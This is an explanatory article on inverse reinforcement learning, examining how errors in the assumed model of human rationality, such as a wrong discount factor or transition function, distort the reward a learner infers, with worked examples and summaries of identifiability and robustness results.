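# How Errors in the Assumed Model of Human Rationality Affect Inferred Rewards

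## How a reward is inferred from behaviour, and where the human model enters

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses an agent's behaviour to work out what it wants. The input is a record of behaviour, such as the routes that drivers take. The output is a reward function, a rule that gives each step the agent can take a number for how much the agent wants it. Engineers use IRL when nobody can write down the goal of a task by hand, and economists use a closely related method called dynamic discrete choice. Researchers have used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate a route-preference function with 360 million parameters, and its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this the largest published application they know of. In AI safety, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and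 others have proposed IRL as a way for machines to learn human values by watching people.

To infer a person's reward function, a learner needs both their behaviour and a human model, which is an assumed rule for how the reward function produces the behaviour. People do not follow any simple rule of this kind, so every human model is partly wrong, and some of its error ends up in the inferred reward.

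Suppose a woman is walking from her house to a café. Her *state* is everything about her situation that affects what happens next, such as which corner she is on and whether the café is open. Her *actions* are the things she can do in that state, such as turn left, turn right or wait for the bus. The *transition function* τ gives the probability that each action leads to each next state. If she waits for the bus, for example, it might come with probability 0.9, and otherwise she is still at the stop. The reward function R assigns a number to each step, a little below zero for each wet block and well above zero for the coffee. The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, so at γ = 0.9 a coffee three steps away counts for 0.9³ = 0.729 of a coffee now. Her *policy* π gives the probability that she takes each action in each state.

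R, τ and γ determine Q*(s, a), the total discounted reward she can expect if she takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. Q* does not determine what she will actually do, so the human model specifies how her policy depends on Q*. IRL uses this model in reverse to infer the reward from the policy.

### The three standard models

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) notes that most IRL algorithms use one of three human models, which it calls behavioural models. The oldest is *optimality*, which assumes that the person only takes actions with the highest Q*.

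*Boltzmann rationality* allows for mistakes and makes costly ones rarer than cheap ones:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q*(s, a′)), with the sum over all actions a′.

The parameter β sets how sharply the person favours the better action. They choose almost at random when β is near zero and almost optimally when it is high. With two actions, the formula implies that the log-odds of choosing one over the other are β times the difference in their Q* values.

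Under *maximal causal entropy* (MCE), the person picks the policy that maximises the expected sum of γᵗ(R + αH), where H is the entropy of the policy at each step, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over actions, and α is a weight. The solution has the same exponential form, with 1/α in place of β and a "soft" version of Q* that takes the person's own later randomness into account. A Boltzmann-rational person, by contrast, rates each action as if they would make no mistakes from the next step on. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the difference with two train routes, one direct and the other slightly faster if the traveller misses no connection. Someone who knows that they make mistakes may sensibly take the direct train. As a result, an MCE policy can give its highest probability to an action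 that is not optimal.

The exponential formula does not specify where the randomness comes from. Rawat and Rust explain that economists usually assume the person chooses optimally and the observer sees only part of what the person sees. On this view, the randomness that IRL researchers tend to interpret as the person's error may instead come from information the observer lacks.

### When the assumed rule is not the real one

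Write g for the process that really turns a person's reward function into their policy, and f for the human model that the learner assumes. The true reward is R*. The learner observes g(R*) and, in the formalism of Skalse and Abate, settles on a reward R_h for which

f(R_h) = g(R*).

If f and g differ, the human model is *misspecified*. The equation describes a learner with unlimited data, so observing more behaviour does not help.

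Suppose a person chooses between a prize worth 1 now and a prize worth 4 that arrives after three steps. The learner is given the value of the first prize and must infer the value R of the second. The person is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and discounts at γ = 0.5, so the later prize is worth 0.125 × 4 = 0.5 to them now. The log-odds of waiting are 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the person waits about 38% of the time. If the learner uses the correct β but assumes γ = 0.9, it solves 0.729R − 1 = −0.5 and infers R ≈ 0.69 instead of 4.

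The fit is perfect because someone with γ = 0.9 and a second prize worth 0.69 would also wait 38% of the time, so the data don't reveal the mistake. It becomes visible when the situation changes. If both prizes were offered without delay, the learner would pick the first on the person's behalf, while the person would take the second about 95% of the time.

This setup treats the steep discounting as a bias in how the person acts, not as part of what they value. The distinction matters only when prizes are delayed, since without a delay 4 beats 1 either way. An assistant that knew R = 4 and regarded the impatience as a bias might plan at γ = 0.9 and wait for the larger prize (2.9 against 1). If the impatience is one of the person's values, the assistant should take the smaller prize now (1 against 0.5). The person's choices are the same under both interpretations, so they cannot show which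 is right.

### What a human model can get wrong

In a 2017 post on the pitfalls of IRL, Steinhardt and Evans described several things a learner can get wrong about a person, including which actions are available to them. If the learner assumes that someone could have taken an action that was in fact unavailable, it may infer from their never taking it that they strongly prefer not to.

Another is what the person knows. Suppose the woman reaches the café and finds it closed. A learner that assumes she knew this beforehand cannot explain the trip by a wish for coffee, so it infers that she wanted a walk. The person can also know more than the record shows. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from healthcare, where a clinician may act on something that never entered the data, making a near-optimal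 treatment look like a poor one. People also do not take in everything in front of them, yet a learner that wrongly assumes unlimited attention may still find a sensible-looking reward that fits their behaviour, as *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) points out.

The human model also includes a planning horizon. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a person who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A learner that concludes the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A learner that identifies the goal but gets some detail of the plan slightly wrong can easily predict less accurately. Selecting models by predictive accuracy would then favour the worse account of what the person wants, and that account would fail as soon as a shortcut to the goal appeared.

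Standard IRL assumes that people plan over the whole future, but there is recent evidence against this. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, built a learner that assumes people look only a limited number of steps ahead, depending on the situation. They tested it on 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. On held-out episodes, it correctly predicted 65% of the pedestrians' actions and 72% of the drivers', compared with 55% and 63% for the standard method. This is clear evidence of better prediction but weaker evidence about rewards, because the reward it learned was consistent with the one from the standard method.

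The last item is systematic bias, which Steinhardt and Evans studied in a simulation. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and puts it off until the last possible day. The work has a utility of −1 for her, and the learner has to infer how much she values finishing. A fully rational person would do such a task on the first day or never. After six days of waiting, a learner that assumed optimality plus random noise assigned a very high probability to Alice not caring about the task. When she finished it after all, the estimate jumped back to roughly where it had started, because the learner now attributed the whole sequence to noise. A second learner allowed for hyperbolic discounting, in which people discount a reward steeply over the first short delay and more gently after that. It never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

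The list is incomplete. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) observes that earlier work, even on human suboptimality, treats the person's policy as fixed, though people learn over time. The reward learner also cannot identify the right human model from the same behaviour alone because, as Kim and colleagues note, many pairs of reward and planning process produce identical behaviour. Whether a small error in f causes only a small error in R_h is a separate question.

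### What stays unknown when the model is right

Even when f = g, the learner can miss R*, because several reward functions may produce exactly the same policy. This is *partial identifiability*, which Steinhardt and Evans describe as related to misspecification but distinct from it. Misspecification can lead the learner to rule out the true reward function, whereas under partial identifiability the true one stays among the candidates, along with others that no amount of data will remove. Three ways of changing a reward function describe most of this ambiguity.

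*Potential shaping* moves reward between earlier and later steps. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state and set

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The added terms cancel along any path, except for −Φ of the starting state, which no choice can affect. In the two-prize case with γ = 0.5, one can remove the later prize's reward of 4 and instead give a reward of 0.5 when the person decides to wait, and they will still wait 38% of the time. The learner in the example avoided this ambiguity only because it assumed that only the prizes carry reward. Economists call such an assumption a normalisation. A typical one, mentioned in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025), sets the immediate reward of an outside option to zero.

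*S′-redistribution* moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's expected reward under τ. If the woman gets a seat on the bus half the time, she makes the same choices with a reward of 2 for sitting and 0 for standing as with a reward of 1 for either. *Positive scaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive constant.

Skalse and Abate proved that, in a given environment, two reward functions rank all policies in the same order if and only if potential shaping, S′-redistribution and positive scaling can turn one into the other. It is easy to see that these changes preserve the order, since shaping shifts the value of every policy by the same amount, redistribution leaves every value unchanged, and scaling multiplies every value by the same positive constant. The less obvious part of the result is that any change that is not a combination of these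 three alters the order of some policies.

How much a learner can recover therefore depends on which of these changes would affect its data. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) derives this for the three standard models. A Boltzmann-rational policy with known β and an MCE policy with known α each determine the reward up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution. Neither change affects the policy ordering, so a learner with the right model of either kind recovers the whole ordering.

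A learner can infer much less from optimal behaviour. An optimal person with γ = 0.5 takes the prize worth 1 every time, which is consistent with any value of the later prize below 8. The learner could infer a value of 4 from the noisy person's 38% because the rate at which such a person chooses the worse option depends on how much worse it is. In general, an optimal policy shows only which actions are best in each state, and even that requires the person to take every optimal action some of the time. Skalse and Abate show that this is not enough to recover the policy ordering, except in trivial environments with one state and two actions.

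All of this holds for one fixed environment. If the bus company starts to guarantee a seat, one of the two reward functions makes the bus ride worth 2 and the other makes it worth 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that when a reward learned under one transition function is used under another, S′-redistribution allows it to give an action any expected value wherever the two transition functions differ. The proof needs rewards that depend on the state an action leads to. If the reward depends only on the current state and the action, S′-redistribution cannot change it, and only potential shaping remains.

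Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study that simpler setting under the MCE model. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers, but the policy has only n(k − 1) independent probabilities, since those in each state must sum to one. That leaves n numbers free, one per state. Cao and colleagues show that for any choice of these numbers as a value function, there is a reward that explains the policy.

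Observing behaviour in more environments reduces this ambiguity. Suppose the learner sees the policies of two agents who share a reward function but have different discount factors or face different transition functions. Cao and colleagues prove that, if the two settings differ enough, at most one reward function fits both policies, up to an added constant. In the two-prize case, a prize of 4 after three steps and a reward of 0.5 for deciding to wait produce the same behaviour at γ = 0.5. At γ = 0.9, a person waits 87% of the time with the prize and only 38% of the time with the reward for deciding to wait.

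The settings differ enough when a set of linear equations has essentially one solution. When the settings are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the reward. The environment the learner sees also matters. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives two grid worlds with the same features and different layouts. A reward learned in the first works in both, while one learned only in the second can fail in the first.

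A second environment can also expose a wrong human model, because there may be no reward that fits both policies. Suppose the person with γ = 0.5 chooses again, with the prize of 4 now one step away. The log-odds of waiting are 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 1. The learner that assumes γ = 0.9 needs R ≈ 2.2 to explain these choices, but the earlier ones gave R ≈ 0.69, so something in its model must be wrong. If the learner can also adjust β, however, β ≈ 6.9 and R ≈ 1.27 fit both sets of choices exactly. A third delay would then reveal a slight misfit, because at two steps this learner predicts that the person waits 55% of the time, and the true figure is 50%.

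## When a small error in the human model gives a small error in the reward

Since no human model is exact, IRL can work for real people only if a nearly right model leads to a nearly right reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that a tiny bias in behaviour can, in the worst case, make the inferred reward arbitrarily wrong. It also proves that the expected error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model, provided that the model meets a condition on its shape.

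### How the study measures error

Hong and colleagues describe a reward function by a list of numbers θ, such as the rewards for reaching various places. The person's true list is θ*. As before, g is the real process and f is the assumed human model. For any θ, both give a probability for each action a in each state s. The learner uses maximum likelihood, picking the list θ_h under which f makes the recorded actions most probable. The reward error is the squared distance ‖θ_h − θ*‖², the sum of the squared differences between matching entries in the two lists.

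For the error in the human model they use the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL = Σ g(a | s, θ*) log [g(a | s, θ*) / f(a | s, θ*)], with the sum over all actions a.

The KL divergence is zero when f and g agree, and large when the person often does things to which f assigns almost no probability. Because θ* appears in both f and g, the divergence reflects how badly the learner would predict the person's behavior even if it were given their true reward.

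This gives one number per state, and Hong and colleagues combine these numbers in two ways. The worst-case version takes the largest value over all states and all reward parameters. The averaged version weights each state by how often the person visits it, so errors in states the person never visits do not count.

### A tiny bias that misleads the learner

The negative result holds even when the worst-case divergence is small. The proof starts from a set of observed actions and constructs a human process g that matches f except in tiny intervals around those actions. There, g makes the observed actions much more likely for a person with a very different reward. The KL divergence can still be made arbitrarily small because the intervals contain so little probability. But the likelihood of the data depends only on the probability density at the observed actions, where f and g disagree.

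Hong and colleagues illustrate this with one observed action in a bandit, a single choice with no later consequences. Here is a version with convenient numbers. A person sets a dial anywhere between 0 and 1. Under f, the probability density of choosing setting a is proportional to exp(θa), so people with a positive θ prefer high settings and people with a negative θ prefer low ones. The learner restricts θ to between −10 and 10. It observes a setting of 0.9 and infers θ ≈ 10, which gives 0.9 a density of about 3.7.

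Suppose that f is right about everyone except people with θ = −10. In an interval one millionth wide around 0.9, their true density is 4, but f gives about 0.001. A learner that knew this would infer θ = −10 from the same observation, because no other value gives 0.9 a density as high as 4. The learner that assumes f is therefore off by 20, although the KL divergence is below 0.00003. With a wider range for θ, the error could be arbitrarily large.

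A person with this quirk would almost never produce such data. Their settings fall in the special interval about four times in a million, and about 86% are below 0.2. From a typical record of their choices, the learner would correctly infer a θ close to −10. In a longer record, every action would have to fall in an interval of this kind, and the chance of that shrinks exponentially with the number of observations. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee for every possible data set, but not one for data a person is likely to produce.

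### A bound for typical data

Hong and colleagues prove such a guarantee for human models that satisfy *strong log-concavity*. The condition is that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of θ, curves downward at a rate of at least c in every direction, for some constant c above zero. Formally, for any θ and θ′,

log f(a | s, θ′) ≤ log f(a | s, θ) + ∇log f(a | s, θ) · (θ′ − θ) − (c/2)‖θ′ − θ‖².

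Here ∇ is the slope with respect to θ, so the first two terms on the right describe a straight line and the last term forces the function below it. By the theorem, the expected squared error in the reward is then at most 2/c times the averaged KL divergence.

With unlimited data, the bound follows in three steps. Let L(θ) be the average of log f(a | s, θ) over the states the person visits and the actions they take there.

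1. The learner picks the θ_h with the highest L, so L(θ*) is at most L(θ_h). Under a wrong model, the true reward usually fits the behaviour worse than the inferred one.
2. No model can predict actions better, on average, than the process that generated them. L(θ_h) is therefore at most the average of log g(a | s, θ*), and the gap L(θ_h) − L(θ*) is at most the average of log g(a | s, θ*) − log f(a | s, θ*). That average is the averaged KL divergence.
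3. L has its peak at θ_h and curves downward at a rate of at least c, so at θ* it has dropped by at least (c/2)‖θ_h − θ*‖². This drop is the same gap as in step 2, which gives ‖θ_h − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × KL.

Only the assumed model f needs to be log-concave for this result to hold. The real process g can have any shape, which matters because nobody knows its actual shape.

The second step is often loose. The exact gap is the KL divergence at θ* minus the misfit that remains at θ_h, so θ_h moves away from θ* only to the extent that a change of reward can explain the model's error. If people behave in a way that no reward would explain under f, the fit is poor but the inferred reward may still be accurate. In the two-prize case, a wrong discount factor does more damage because changing the value of the later prize explains all of the misfit.

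The bound also applies to the dial example, where the density is log-concave with c ≈ 0.01 over the range from −10 to 10. For the person with the quirk, the squared error with unlimited data is at most about 200 × 0.00003 = 0.006, so the learner's estimate is within 0.08 of −10. The same person and model illustrate both theorems, depending only on whether the data are typical.

A real record is finite, which adds sampling error. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) analyses this error for MCE models whose rewards are weighted sums of known features. It shows that, even under misspecification, the squared distance between the estimate from n trajectories and the best-fitting reward θ_h shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. More data therefore brings the estimate closer to θ_h but does not change the distance from θ_h to θ*.

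### What the constant c means

Suppose a person chooses between two actions, and the first has probability p and log-odds θ. The curvature c is then p(1 − p), so the factor 2/c is 8 at p = 0.5 and about 202 at p = 0.99.

When the model's predicted choice probability is off by one percentage point, the resulting error in the inferred reward depends on θ*. For a person with θ* = 0.02, the model predicts the first action 50.5% of the time. If they actually choose it 49.5% of the time, the learner infers θ_h = −0.02, a squared error of 0.0016. For a person with θ* ≈ 4.6, the model predicts the first action 99% of the time. If they actually choose it 98% of the time, the learner infers about 3.9, a squared error of 0.49, which is about 300 times larger. The bound on the squared error is 0.0016 in the first case and 0.79 in the second.

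When people rarely choose the worse action, a small misjudgement about those rare choices greatly changes the inferred strength of their preference. The bound is therefore weakest for people who act most reliably on what they want. The same c has to hold for every θ that the learner considers, so allowing very strong preferences weakens the guarantee for everyone. If θ can be arbitrarily large, the curvature has no positive lower bound and the theorem does not apply.

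### When the condition fails

Hong and colleagues show with a 3×3 grid that a human model can violate log-concavity. In a simpler example, a person chooses between a path to a prize worth θ, which they can take or leave, and a path to nothing. Since a Boltzmann-rational person ignores their own later mistakes, they value the first path at θ if θ is positive and at zero otherwise. With β = 1, they choose the first path 50% of the time whenever θ is zero or negative, and 88% of the time at θ = 2. The log-probability of choosing it is therefore −0.69 at both θ = −2 and θ = 0, and −0.13 at θ = 2. A concave function is never lower at a midpoint than the average of its values at the two ends, but here the value at the midpoint is −0.69 and the average is −0.41. The curve is also flat below zero, since how much the person dislikes the prize doesn't affect how often they choose each path.

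Many results in Hong and colleagues' study depend on strong log-concavity. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object that this condition is opaque and that the study leaves it mostly unexamined. Hong and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they do not settle whether to expect the condition to hold in typical circumstances.

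Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour have since answered part of the question for the MCE model. They prove that the log-likelihood of whole trajectories is concave in the reward when actions have deterministic outcomes. When outcomes are random, the average log-likelihood over unlimited data is still concave, but the log-likelihood of a finite dataset may not be.

The counterexample has two steps. A person starts in state x, where one action leads to state y for certain and the other leads to x or y with equal probability. At the second step, the person can collect a reward of θ_x in x or θ_y in y, or take nothing. In the only recorded trajectory, the person takes the gamble, lands in y and collects the reward. The negative log-likelihood, which is lower for a better fit, is 1.29 at (θ_x, θ_y) = (2, 4) and 1.48 at (−4, 2), but 1.64 halfway between them, at (−1, 3). A learner that searches for the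 best reward in small steps can therefore get stuck. This happens because the person took a gamble that makes most sense if x is attractive, but landed in y by chance.

Even where the likelihood is concave, c may be zero. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the average curvature in the MCE model equals, up to a constant factor, the Fisher information, a standard measure of how much the data reveal about a parameter. Potential shaping doesn't change the policy, so the likelihood has zero curvature in that direction. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the curvature is also zero for rewards in states the person cannot reach.

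This connects the condition to another of Skalse and Abate's objections, that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward. Because of partial identifiability, several rewards usually fit equally well. If θ lists the reward of every possible step, potential shaping is always available, so c is zero and 2/c is infinite. The bound can apply only after the learner has narrowed the possible rewards until no two produce the same behaviour, for example by assuming that only the prizes carry reward. If that assumption is wrong, the true reward may not be among the candidates.

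### False beliefs and myopia

Hong and colleagues apply their theorem to two biases. A person may have false beliefs about the transition function, such as thinking the bus comes less often than it does, or may be myopic, with a lower discount factor than the learner assumes. For each bias, they bound the reward error in terms of the size of the bias, so a learner that is nearly right about the person's beliefs or discount factor is also nearly right about the reward.

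For a Boltzmann-rational person, a small change in τ or γ changes Q* only a little, and the action probabilities depend smoothly on Q*, so they also change only a little. The size of the change in Q* depends on how far ahead the person looks. If all rewards lie between −1 and 1, replacing γ₁ with γ₂ changes Q* by at most |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)). Going from 0.5 to 0.6 changes it by at most 0.5, whereas going from 0.98 to 0.99 can change it by as much as 50. An error of 0.01 in the discount factor may therefore be serious when the person cares about the distant future.

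The two-prize example fits this pattern. When the true γ is 0.5 and the prize is worth 4, a learner that assumes γ = 0.9 infers a value of 0.69, one that assumes 0.6 infers 2.3, and one that assumes 0.51 infers 3.8. If the learner considers values from 0 to 4, the theorem's bound on the error is 4.7 at an assumed γ of 0.9, and the actual error is 3.3. That bound is useless because any guess in the range would be within 4 of the truth. The bound becomes informative as the assumed discount factor approaches the real one.

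The example works because the value of one prize is the only unknown. Skalse and Abate prove that when any reward function is possible, even an arbitrarily small error in γ or τ can lead to a very wrong reward.

### The experiments

Hong and colleagues then tested whether the reward error shrinks with the model error in practice. They began with three gridworlds of 8 × 4 squares, in which the agent slips 30% of the time. The learner had to infer one reward, whose true value was 3. They also used Lunar Lander, a simulated task of steering a spacecraft to the ground. In both cases they simulated people with built-in biases, so they knew the true reward and the true human process.

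A test with human data used recordings of 10 people to train a policy to imitate them, a technique called behavioural cloning. The test treated this cloned policy as the real human process and compared it with human models of varying accuracy. In all these settings, better human models went with more accurate rewards, which supports the theory.

The learner had to infer only one number each time, which avoids most of the difficulties with c. With a single unknown reward, a learner cannot confuse a prize at the end of a path with a series of smaller rewards along the way. The results therefore show that the bound describes what happens in simple problems but provide little evidence about problems with hundreds of unknown rewards.

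The human test is also limited by how Hong and colleagues made the assumed model more accurate. They blended it with the cloned policy in increasing proportions, which moves every predicted probability directly towards the correct value. Psychologists would instead, for instance, add a theory of how people discount future rewards or what they pay attention to, which may improve some predictions while making others worse. The theorem still applies to these models if their averaged KL divergence is small, but the experiment did not test how quickly the inferred reward improves as a psychological theory improves.

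### Whether squared distance is the right measure

Skalse and Abate also object to measuring the reward error by squared distance. Multiplying a reward function by 1,000 moves it very far in squared distance but doesn't change how it ranks policies. Conversely, a reward function with tiny values is very close to its own negative, which ranks all policies in the opposite order. In the two-action example above, the learner with a squared error of 0.49 still ranks the actions correctly, while the one with a squared error of 0.0016 ranks them in reverse.

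The objection is strongest when the scale of the rewards is unknown. If the scale is fixed, a small distance does limit the harm. Suppose θ lists the reward of every possible step and no entry is off by more than d. The total discounted reward of any policy is then off by at most d/(1 − γ), so the person loses at most 2d/(1 − γ) when an assistant optimises the inferred reward. This bound holds under any transition function, so it also applies in new environments. In the 0.0016 case, the person is nearly indifferent and loses only 0.02 by getting the wrong action. But we cannot tell from the squared distance whether 0.02 is a trivial loss or the most the person could have lost.

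Villin and colleagues also measure the loss directly for MCE models, with value that includes the entropy term. They assume that a single reward close to the true one makes f predict the person's behaviour exactly in every environment the learner observes. The loss from using the inferred reward is then at most proportional to the sum of a sampling error, which shrinks with more data, and the loss that the person's own mistakes cause them. If the learner has only misjudged how random the person is, the second term grows at most with the square of the relative mismatch, so its bound is about a quarter as large for a 5% misjudgement as for a 10% one.

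The assumption about a single nearby reward is hard to satisfy. The person with the two prizes violates it when the learner assumes γ = 0.9, because no single value of the later prize fits their choices at both delays.

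## Which errors in the human model are harmless, and which are not

A learner can get the numbers in a reward function wrong and still rank the person's options correctly. In 2023, Skalse and Abate worked out which errors in the human model have only this harmless effect. They group reward functions into classes and count the inferred reward as correct if it is in the same class as the true one. Two rewards share a class under the weaker of their two standards if they have the same optimal policies, and under the stricter one if they rank all policies in the same order.

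A human model f is *robust* to the real process g if R_h and R* are in the same class whenever f(R_h) = g(R*). The definition also requires that f and g differ, that f can explain every policy g produces, and that a learner using f would infer a reward in the right class if f were correct.

If f meets the last of these requirements, it is robust to g exactly when g(R) = f(t(R)) for some rule t that changes rewards without moving them out of their class. If g has this form, the learner observes f(t(R*)) and infers t(R*) or an equivalent reward, which is in the same class as R*. Conversely, if f is robust to g, let t(R) be the reward that the learner infers from a person with reward R. This reward is in the same class as R, and f(t(R)) = g(R) because the inferred reward fits the behaviour perfectly. An error is therefore harmless only if the person acts as f predicts for someone with an equivalent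 reward.

### What each standard model tolerates

The optimality model tolerates no errors. It makes the same prediction for all rewards with the same optimal policies, so f(t(R)) = f(R) whenever t(R) has the same optimal policies as R. Under the stricter standard, which requires recovering the ordering of policies, the model fails even when it is correct, because optimal behaviour does not reveal that ordering.

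Boltzmann rationality is a more forgiving assumption. A learner that makes it infers the right optimal policies if and only if the person takes every action some of the time and the best actions most often. Suppose someone chooses between three cafés every day, and a visit is worth 2 at A, 1 at B and 0 at C. They go to A 67% of the time, to B 9% and to C 24%, perhaps because C is on a familiar route. A learner that assumes β = 1 infers rewards of about 2, 0 and 1. It correctly picks A, but if A closed, it would send the person to C even though B is better.

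A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality gets the whole ordering right only if the person is Boltzmann-rational and any error is only in β. An error in β is harmless because the model depends on β and the rewards only through their product, so halving the assumed β just doubles the inferred rewards. A learner that assumes maximal causal entropy (MCE) can likewise be wrong only about the entropy weight α if it is to get the ordering right. If the person follows an MCE policy but the learner assumes Boltzmann rationality, the learner may infer the wrong optimal policy, because an MCE policy can favour an action that is not optimal.

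In the long version of their work, Skalse and Abate explain why other models are also likely to tolerate errors of scale. If a continuous model ignored the size of rewards, shrinking any reward towards zero would leave the predicted policy unchanged. By continuity, that policy would have to match the one predicted for a reward of zero, so the model would predict the same behaviour for everyone, whatever their reward. The predictions of a useful continuous model must therefore depend on the size of rewards, even though size does not affect the policy ordering.

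Even a wrong β is harmless only in the environment where the learner observed the behaviour. In the two-prize case, the person discounts at γ = 0.5 and has log-odds of −0.5 for waiting. A learner that knows γ but assumes β = 0.5 instead of 1 solves 0.5 × (0.125R − 1) = −0.5 and infers that the later prize is worth 0. The learner correctly infers that taking the first prize is better at the original delay. Without the delay, it would still choose the first prize, although the second is worth four times as much.

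The 2023 results also imply that none of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or transition function. Skalse and Abate presumed at the time that a small error in either would still give a similar policy ordering. They could not check this with classes, because classes treat a slight error in the ordering the same as a complete reversal.

### Measuring the size of an error

In 2024, Skalse and Abate returned to the question using the STARC distance, a measure they had developed with four colleagues to compare two reward functions.

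1. For each reward, consider all the rewards that potential shaping and S′-redistribution can turn it into, and take the one with the smallest length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries).
2. Divide this reward by its length, so that scale no longer matters. If its length is zero, leave it as it is.
3. Take half the ordinary straight-line distance between the two results.

In the café example, the first step amounts to subtracting the average reward. The true rewards (2, 1, 0) become (1, 0, −1) and the inferred rewards (2, 0, 1) become (1, −1, 0). Both have length √2. Dividing each by its length leaves them a distance of 1 apart, and the STARC distance is half of that, 0.5. It would be 0 if the two rewards ranked all policies the same way and 1 if they ranked them in opposite order. Skalse and Abate describe 0.5 as the distance between nearly orthogonal rewards, but by their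 formula a right angle gives 0.71, and 0.5 corresponds to 60 degrees.

Suppose an assistant replaces one policy with another that the inferred reward rates at least as highly. The person's loss, as a share of the gap between their best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the STARC distance between the inferred reward and their true reward. For some replacements of this kind, the loss is also at least a smaller constant times that distance. Both constants depend on the environment. An older measure called EPIC lacks these guarantees, and S′-redistribution alone can bring its value close to the maximum.

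The bound covers every change of policy that doesn't lower the inferred reward, not just a switch to the policy that maximizes it. Alternating between A and B has an inferred reward of 1 per day, and so does always going to C. Switching from the first to the second lowers the true reward from 1.5 to 0 per day, or 75% of the range. But an assistant that chose the café with the highest inferred reward would choose A and lose no true reward. A large STARC distance therefore means that some change covered by the bound greatly lowers the true reward, though the assistant may never make that change.

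The lemma also applies to this measure. A Boltzmann or MCE model keeps the STARC distance within 0.1 exactly when the person acts as if their reward had first changed by a limited amount. In the long version, Skalse and Abate allow a change of up to about 20% of the length from step 1, plus any change that preserves the ordering. This condition is exact but hard to check for a real bias, so they also study some specific errors.

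### Small changes in behaviour

Skalse and Abate prove that a model that predicts nearly the right behaviour is guaranteed to give nearly the right reward if and only if it assigns clearly different policies to rewards that are far apart. Otherwise, two people who want very different things can behave almost alike, and a slight error in the model is enough to make us mistake one person's reward for the other's.

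No continuous model meets this condition for any STARC tolerance below 1. If a reward R does not rate all policies equally, then for any positive number ε, the rewards εR and −εR rank policies in opposite order, so their STARC distance is 1. But when ε is tiny, both rewards are close to zero, so a continuous model predicts nearly the same behaviour for them. In the earlier two-action example, people with opposite preferences of 0.02 differed by only one percentage point in how often they chose the first action.

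Skalse and Abate show that excluding tiny rewards by requiring all reward functions to have the same length does not help. For example, one person might get 100.01 from the first action and 99.99 from the second, while another gets the reverse. The two rewards have the same large length, but nearly all of it comes from the 100 that both actions share, which has no effect on behaviour.

Limiting the length from step 1 helps, because the limit applies only to the part of the reward that affects choices. The length needs both a lower and an upper limit. The lower limit excludes people who are nearly indifferent between all policies, and the upper limit excludes people whose preferences are so strong that they almost always take the best action and reveal little about the others. Within these limits, for any given tolerance, a Boltzmann model with known β withstands all changes in behaviour below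 a certain size.

A nearly indifferent person loses little in absolute terms when an assistant reverses their preferences. STARC still treats the reversal as the worst possible error because it measures the loss relative to how much the person could gain or lose.

### A slightly wrong discount factor

If the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, the standard models cannot guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5 between the inferred and true rewards. Skalse and Abate prove this using potential shaping, which they illustrate with three states. A person can go from the first state to the last either directly or through the middle one.

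Suppose Ann gets 1 for the direct route, 0 for the first step of the detour and 2 for the second. Ben's rewards are the same, except that he gets 90 more for the first step of the detour and 100 less for the second, which makes them 90 and −98. At γ = 0.9, these differences change the value of the detour by 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0, so Ann and Ben behave identically. At γ = 0.95, they change it by 90 − 0.95 × 100 = −5. The detour is then worth 1.9 to Ann and −3.1 to Ben, while the direct route is worth 1 to both.

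If Ann and Ben both discount at 0.9 and the learner assumes 0.95, it has the same data about each and infers the same reward. But at 0.95 Ann should take the detour and Ben should not, so the learner is wrong about at least one of them. Moving larger amounts of reward between the two steps widens the gap without limit, and can produce pairs of rewards with identical behaviour and a STARC distance of almost 1. No single answer can be much closer than 0.5 to both rewards in such a pair. The guarantee still fails if policies are ranked at γ = 0.9, because the learner's model cannot distinguish rewards that differ by potential shaping at 0.95, and these can be far apart at 0.9.

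The smaller the error in γ, the more extreme the rewards must be to create the same gap. If the learner assumed γ = 0.901, a gap of 5 would take shifts of 4,500 and 5,000. Real errors may be much larger, since Skalse and Abate note that published estimates of human discount rates vary widely.

### A slightly wrong transition function

The same limit of 0.5 applies to errors in the transition function, even an error in only one action in one state. The limit applies to any model that derives behaviour from Q*, because S′-redistribution leaves Q* unchanged.

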